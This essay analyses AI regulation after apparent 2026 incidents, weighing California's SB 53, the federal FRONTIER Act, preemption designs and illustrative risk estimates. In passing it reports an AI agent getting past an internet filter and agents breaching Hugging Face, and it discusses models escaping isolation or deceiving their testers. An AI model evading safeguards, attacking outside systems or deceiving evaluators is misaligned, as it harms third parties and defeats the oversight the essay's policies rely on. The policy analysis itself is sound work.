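| Who | Response | Time taken |
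|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused most work with its most capable models after an agent got past an internet filter on September 20 | About 5 days |
| California Assembly | Questioned officials and companies about the Hugging Face breach | 20 days after OpenAI admitted its role |
| OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training | 29 days after it linked its agents to the breach |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Turned the June draft into the FRONTIER Act | 49 days |
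| White House | Signed a voluntary accord with six companies | 70 days after OpenAI admitted its role |
| California | Put SB 53 into force | 359 days after its introduction |
| Congress | Pass a frontier AI law | Not done six months after the June draft |

California took about 23 months to get a frontier AI law into force, counting from Senator Wiener's introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024. His second attempt, SB 53, moved quickly for a law. He introduced it in January 2025 and added the main transparency duties in July, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

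Amending the law could take almost as long. On August 21, 2026, ten days before the legislative session ended, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. If legislators pass an amendment in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, almost 18 months after the breach. They could make it effective immediately only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Congress is slower. Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page draft into 11 bills so that different committees could work on them at once. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." At a panel that Keith covered in December, neither Utah's Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

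Even then, the new powers would take time to work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing verification organizations. If Congress passed the bill in December 2027, licensing could begin around June 2028, 23 months after the breach. By then, an ability that doubles every four months would have doubled almost six times.

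Company pauses are much faster, but the companies decide when to end them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes holding its largest planned training run until August 28, less than six weeks after it linked its agents to Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI said its September pause would last until it was confident in new safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), but no law would have stopped it from resuming earlier.

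The executive branch can also restrict a model quickly without a new law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that officials seemed to be caught by surprise and used powers that Congress had not designed for AI, without due process for the company. Courts might reject the legal basis for such a restriction, and a company could hardly predict when officials would impose another.

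### What the incidents changed

The clearest political effect of the July breach is OpenAI's request that California toughen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. OpenAI made the request a month after admitting its role in the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that no other major AI company had asked for changes to the law. OpenAI also asked for a requirement to monitor models for almost exactly what its agents had done at Hugging Face. It may have wanted safer rules, or it may have expected stricter rules anyway and preferred to help write them.

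The breach probably had less influence on the FRONTIER Act than the timing suggests. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's admission, but they had been revising it for seven weeks. Trahan's summary, whose file name is dated July 21, the day of the admission, already describes the power to suspend a model. The sponsors had probably settled on that power before they knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

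An earlier disclosure contributed more to the bill. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and Bullock reports that Trahan wrote that they motivated her to support a federal bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. He and Trahan released their draft about two months after the announcement. So a company published evidence of a dangerous ability, and a member of Congress acted on it before any catastrophe. This is some of the best evidence for the disclosure-first view, although it is unclear how much SB 53, then in force, added to what Anthropic would have published anyway.

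Public opinion had also turned before July. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites a survey from earlier that year in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a November election exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centers, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, since they also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers.

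Sixteen days after that election, Trahan released her plan to let stricter state laws survive. Her party had just won both chambers, which made Obernolte's agreement less important, so the election explains this change better than the breach does. The incidents more naturally explain her reported plan to widen incident reporting.

The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the White House accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord can't be traced to a single event, because by the time the companies signed it on September 29, several more incidents had come to light and the heads of leading AI companies had publicly asked for a slower pace.

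### Whether a crisis opens a window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. Kingdon described three processes that usually develop separately: people recognize a problem, specialists work out possible solutions, and the political mood or the people in power change. When all three come together, a policy window opens, and someone with a proposal ready can get it passed. The window usually closes soon, because attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough.

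In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how disasters open such windows. He used the term "focusing events" for sudden, uncommon events that do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance legislation in Congress, partly because an organized community of earthquake scientists and engineers pressed for particular measures.

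Congress had debated oil-spill liability for more than a decade without agreeing on a comprehensive law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in March 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, in August 1990. A law passed as quickly after the Hugging Face breach would arrive in December 2027, so by that standard it is too early to conclude that the 2026 incidents failed to produce a federal law.

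Nate Soares of MIRI expects warning shots to change little, just as he thinks COVID-19 did little to change risky research on viruses. Kingdon's theory can account for that failure, because scientists disagreed about whether a laboratory had caused the pandemic and about what to do if one had. It also explains why MIRI wants governments to have a plan before the next incident. The two sides therefore agree that a shock is not enough unless a suitable policy is ready.

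They differ on how likely the right policy is to be ready and to pass. In July 2026 Congress had a bipartisan proposal for audits and emergency powers, so a policy window could plausibly produce something like the FRONTIER Act. It could hardly produce an international halt, because no comparable draft treaty had government support. Soares's pessimism is therefore more convincing about the policy he thinks necessary than about policy in general. His view would become more convincing if Congress let the FRONTIER Act die after another serious incident, and less convincing if a shock quickly led to limits on AI development itself.

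SB 53 also has a weakness under Birkland's definition. A focusing event has to be known to the public, but California keeps its incident reports confidential. A confidential report might help an official who already has the power to act. But when a report reveals a gap in the state's powers, California mainly needs it to build pressure for a new law, and a confidential report can't do that.

### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

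American drug law is an example of a weak rule that Congress later strengthened. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly punished false labels and required medicine labels to list certain dangerous ingredients, but it did not require safety tests. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. Regulators could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Within about eight months, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

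The weak law helped in this case, since it let regulators take the medicine off the shelves and meant that an agency was already in place to administer the stronger law. But the stronger law came only after 32 years and a disaster. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933, and the deaths led Congress to pass it.

Chemical regulation is a less encouraging example. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. In 1991 a court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos, which showed how hard the law was to use even against a well-known danger. Congress did not substantially strengthen the law until 2016. By then several states had passed their own chemical rules, which gave manufacturers a reason to accept a stronger federal law in exchange for more uniform rules.

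Psychology offers little help. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) pooled experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some experiments found the opposite. A legislature facing lobbyists is also not much like a person deciding whether to sign a petition.

The short history of frontier AI laws mostly supports the hopeful view. Bullock notes that parts of the June federal draft copy SB 53 almost word for word. New York and Illinois also based their laws on California's and made some parts stricter. SB 53 may have made those laws easier to write, though many of the same campaigners and legislators would have pushed for them anyway.

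AI rules can also get weaker. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before any court had tested it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the replacement relies on notices and that EPIC, Butler's group, thinks it removes important safety and testing requirements. Colorado therefore moved from a stricter rule to something closer to disclosure.

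The drug and chemical cases suggest that what follows weak rules depends on whether anyone remains free to adopt stronger ones, and a federal law can take that freedom away. None of this evidence shows that weak rules reliably lead to strong ones or reliably block them.

### What preemption does to a warning

Suppose a report reveals that a new kind of model is dangerous, and that Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing an adequate rule in time, while the states together have a 40 percent chance if they are free to act. If those chances are independent, there is a 52 percent chance that Congress or the states will act in time. If federal law bars the states from acting, the chance falls to 20 percent, and the report loses more than 60 percent of its value even though it is just as accurate and just as early.

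The June draft's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development would have come close to this. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how its authors describe it. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. A state that learned of a dangerous training method might therefore be unable to ban the sale of models trained that way.

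AI would advance a great deal in three years at the rates METR has measured. The table also shows the result if a state needs another year after the freeze ends to pass a law, about as long as SB 53 took.

| Doubling time | Doublings during the freeze | Growth in the length of task AI can do | Doublings if a state then takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 | 35 times | 7 |
| 4 months | 9 | 500 times | 12 |
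| 89 days | 12 | 5,000 times | 16 |

Bullock's strongest objection to the June draft was that it would block future state laws. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 were meant as foundations for later laws, and he expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. A freeze would prevent this even as the evidence for such laws grew.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has a narrower ban, but the ban has no end date. Judging by the wording alone, states could probably still set a safety standard, but they would have trouble enforcing it because they could not demand new reports or audits to check compliance. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports, which would help, but they would learn only what federal law required companies to disclose.

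Even without preemption, states already face federal pressure over AI laws. Fiefia's disclosure bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to the Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. An executive order also threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money over AI laws that the administration considers onerous. So states may be much less likely to act on a warning than their legal powers suggest.

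### The case for one national standard

A federal rule could be much better at turning information into action. Bullock thinks national security risks from AI may need serious regulation within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the money, expertise and legal authority to provide it.

Audits are one area where a federal agency could do more than state law. Illinois's law lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, and it describes the required standards only in general terms. Bullock fears that auditors will compete to demand the least from the companies that hire them. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licenses, and limit conflicts of interest. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock says that xAI has complied with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to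 demand more.

State rules can also conflict. The trade group leader Matt Schruers gave Keith's panel the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do so. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that engineers will have less time for safety if they have to reconcile fifty sets of definitions.

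This argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, which are few, similar and aimed mainly at rich companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that Schruers's group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but almost none of those concern catastrophic risk. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so the estimate is of little use for judging what it would cost a company to report an escaped model.

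A single standard can have more than one enforcer. Under the June draft, state attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Shared enforcement would guard against a federal official who ignored violations, but states still could not change the standard if it proved too weak.

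Bullock concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad, even though it had the best federal framework yet. He thought it would be a reasonable trade to preempt only state disclosure and audit laws and replace them with stronger federal versions. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption, he still wanted changes but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

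His case for the trade depends on federal rulemaking, audits and expertise. A disclosure-only federal law would provide little of this, though it would still give companies one set of forms. Companies want preemption, and Trahan accepted it in return for audits and other duties. If Congress grants it in return for reports alone, safety advocates will no longer be able to trade it for more, and companies will have less reason to accept a stronger bill later.

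### Ceilings, floors, sunsets and triggers

Congress can design preemption in several ways. The table uses the earlier example, in which Congress has a 20 percent chance of acting on a warning in time and the states have a 40 percent chance. The trigger is a rule in the federal law that frees the states to act once a specified event occurs. The example assumes that 70 percent of serious warnings would activate it.

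| Design | What it does | Chance that someone acts on a warning in time |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Bars stricter state rules | 20% |
| Floor | Overrides only weaker state rules | 52% |
| Ceiling with a three-year sunset | Bars stricter state rules until the ban expires | 20% for three years, then 52% |
| Ceiling with a trigger | Bars stricter state rules until a specified event occurs | 42% |

A ceiling could still beat a floor if it came with enough new federal power. Suppose a federal official gained the authority to suspend a dangerous model and had a 50 percent chance of using it in time. Combined with Congress's 20 percent chance of acting, the chance that someone acts would be 60 percent, even with the states preempted. The new authority has to be at least as likely to work as the state action it replaces, which is 40 percent here, and a disclosure-only ceiling adds no such authority.

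The best design would combine a floor with that federal power. In the example, the chance that someone acts would rise to 76 percent. But a floor keeps only stricter state laws, and it can be unclear which laws are stricter. Suppose federal law gives companies 72 hours to report many kinds of incident, and a state requires reports within 24 hours but for fewer kinds. A company could argue in court that the state law is weaker overall. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by keeping any state rule that a company can obey along with the federal one, as it would under the ordinary conflict preemption that Butler prefers.

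A sunset is an end date for all or part of a law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that under the June draft, the federal duties on transparency and audits would expire after three years, along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. Companies would want to renew the freeze and safety advocates would want to renew the duties, so both would have a reason to negotiate. But if talks failed, the federal duties would end, and some states might not have replacements ready.

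Cigarette warnings show what such negotiations can produce. In 1965 Congress required a short health warning on cigarette packs. In return, it barred the states and the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. The approaching end of that restriction led federal regulators to propose tougher rules, and Congress responded with a law that took cigarette commercials off television and radio from January 1971. In exchange for the industry's loss of broadcast advertising, the law barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no end date. Congress did not loosen that restriction until 2009.

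A trigger, like the "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock suggest, takes effect when a danger appears rather than on a set date. Congress could decide now that a model's escape from isolation, for example, would free the states to act or require a federal review within 30 days. The closest provision in the FRONTIER Act requires verification organizations to refer imminent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce. It covers only the very largest developers, and the Secretary may decide not to act.

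If a company's own incident report lifts the freeze, the company has a new reason not to report. A finding by an outside evaluator would be harder to suppress. Another possible trigger is a rise in the measured pace of AI research, which could take effect before anyone is hurt. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3, so a trigger set at two would invite years of argument about the measurement.

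Regulators should also have the power to both tighten and loosen the rules. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower them. The agency could therefore exempt companies on its own, but it might need Congress to extend the law to developers who learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

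### Judging a disclosure law under uncertainty

Someone who doesn't know which threat model is right can still estimate how much a disclosure law would help. The table below covers three possibilities: dangerous abilities arrive gradually and visibly, they arrive fast, or models deceive the people testing them. All the numbers are illustrative. The third column gives the chance of a catastrophe under each possibility.

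| Possibility | Credence | Risk of catastrophe if true | Contribution to total risk | Share of that risk disclosure removes | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points | 20% | 0.10 points |
| Fast | 30% | 10% | 3 points | 5% | 0.15 points |
| Deceptive | 20% | 20% | 4 points | 1% | 0.04 points |
| Total | 100% | | 7.5 points | | 0.29 points |

The law removes 0.29 of 7.5 percentage points of risk, or about 3.9 percent of the total. Averaging the shares in the fifth column by credence overstates this effect. Half of 20 percent, plus 30 percent of 5 percent, plus 20 percent of 1 percent comes to 11.7 percent, but this gives the gradual case half the weight when it contributes only one fifteenth of the risk.

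The law can still be well worth having. A reduction of 0.29 percentage points is about a one in 345 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, that chance is worth $29 billion, far more than the paperwork would cost. But about 96 percent of the original risk remains.

| Change to the example | Total risk | Risk removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
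| None | 7.5% | 0.29 points | 3.9% |
| Credences of 80% gradual, 15% fast, 5% deceptive | 3.3% | 0.25 points | 7.4% |
| Credences of 20% gradual, 40% fast, 40% deceptive | 12.2% | 0.32 points | 2.6% |
| Risk in the gradual case is 5% | 9.5% | 0.69 points | 7.3% |
| Disclosure removes 40% of the risk in the gradual case | 7.5% | 0.39 points | 5.2% |
| Disclosure removes 15% of the risk in the fast case | 7.5% | 0.59 points | 7.9% |
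| Disclosure removes 10% of the risk in the deceptive case | 7.5% | 0.65 points | 8.7% |

With the more pessimistic credences, the law removes a smaller share of the risk but slightly more risk in total, because there is more to remove. Pessimists and optimists can thus support the same law for different reasons. Based on the table, doubling the law's effect in the gradual case would remove another 0.10 points of risk, while tripling its small effect in the fast case would remove another 0.30. Faster reports on internal models, sent to someone who can act on them, might therefore reduce risk more than better reports on released models.

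Federal preemption would end the chance that states pass stronger laws. Suppose existing state disclosure laws already remove the 0.29 points and stronger ones would remove 0.67. If the states had a 25 percent chance of passing the stronger laws in time, preemption would give up a quarter of the 0.38-point difference, or about 0.10 points. To make up for that loss, a federal disclosure rule would have to be about a third more effective than the existing state rules, or about two thirds more effective if the states' chance were 50 percent. A federal law that copied SB 53 would be unlikely to meet either threshold, since the leading companies already have to comply with SB 53.
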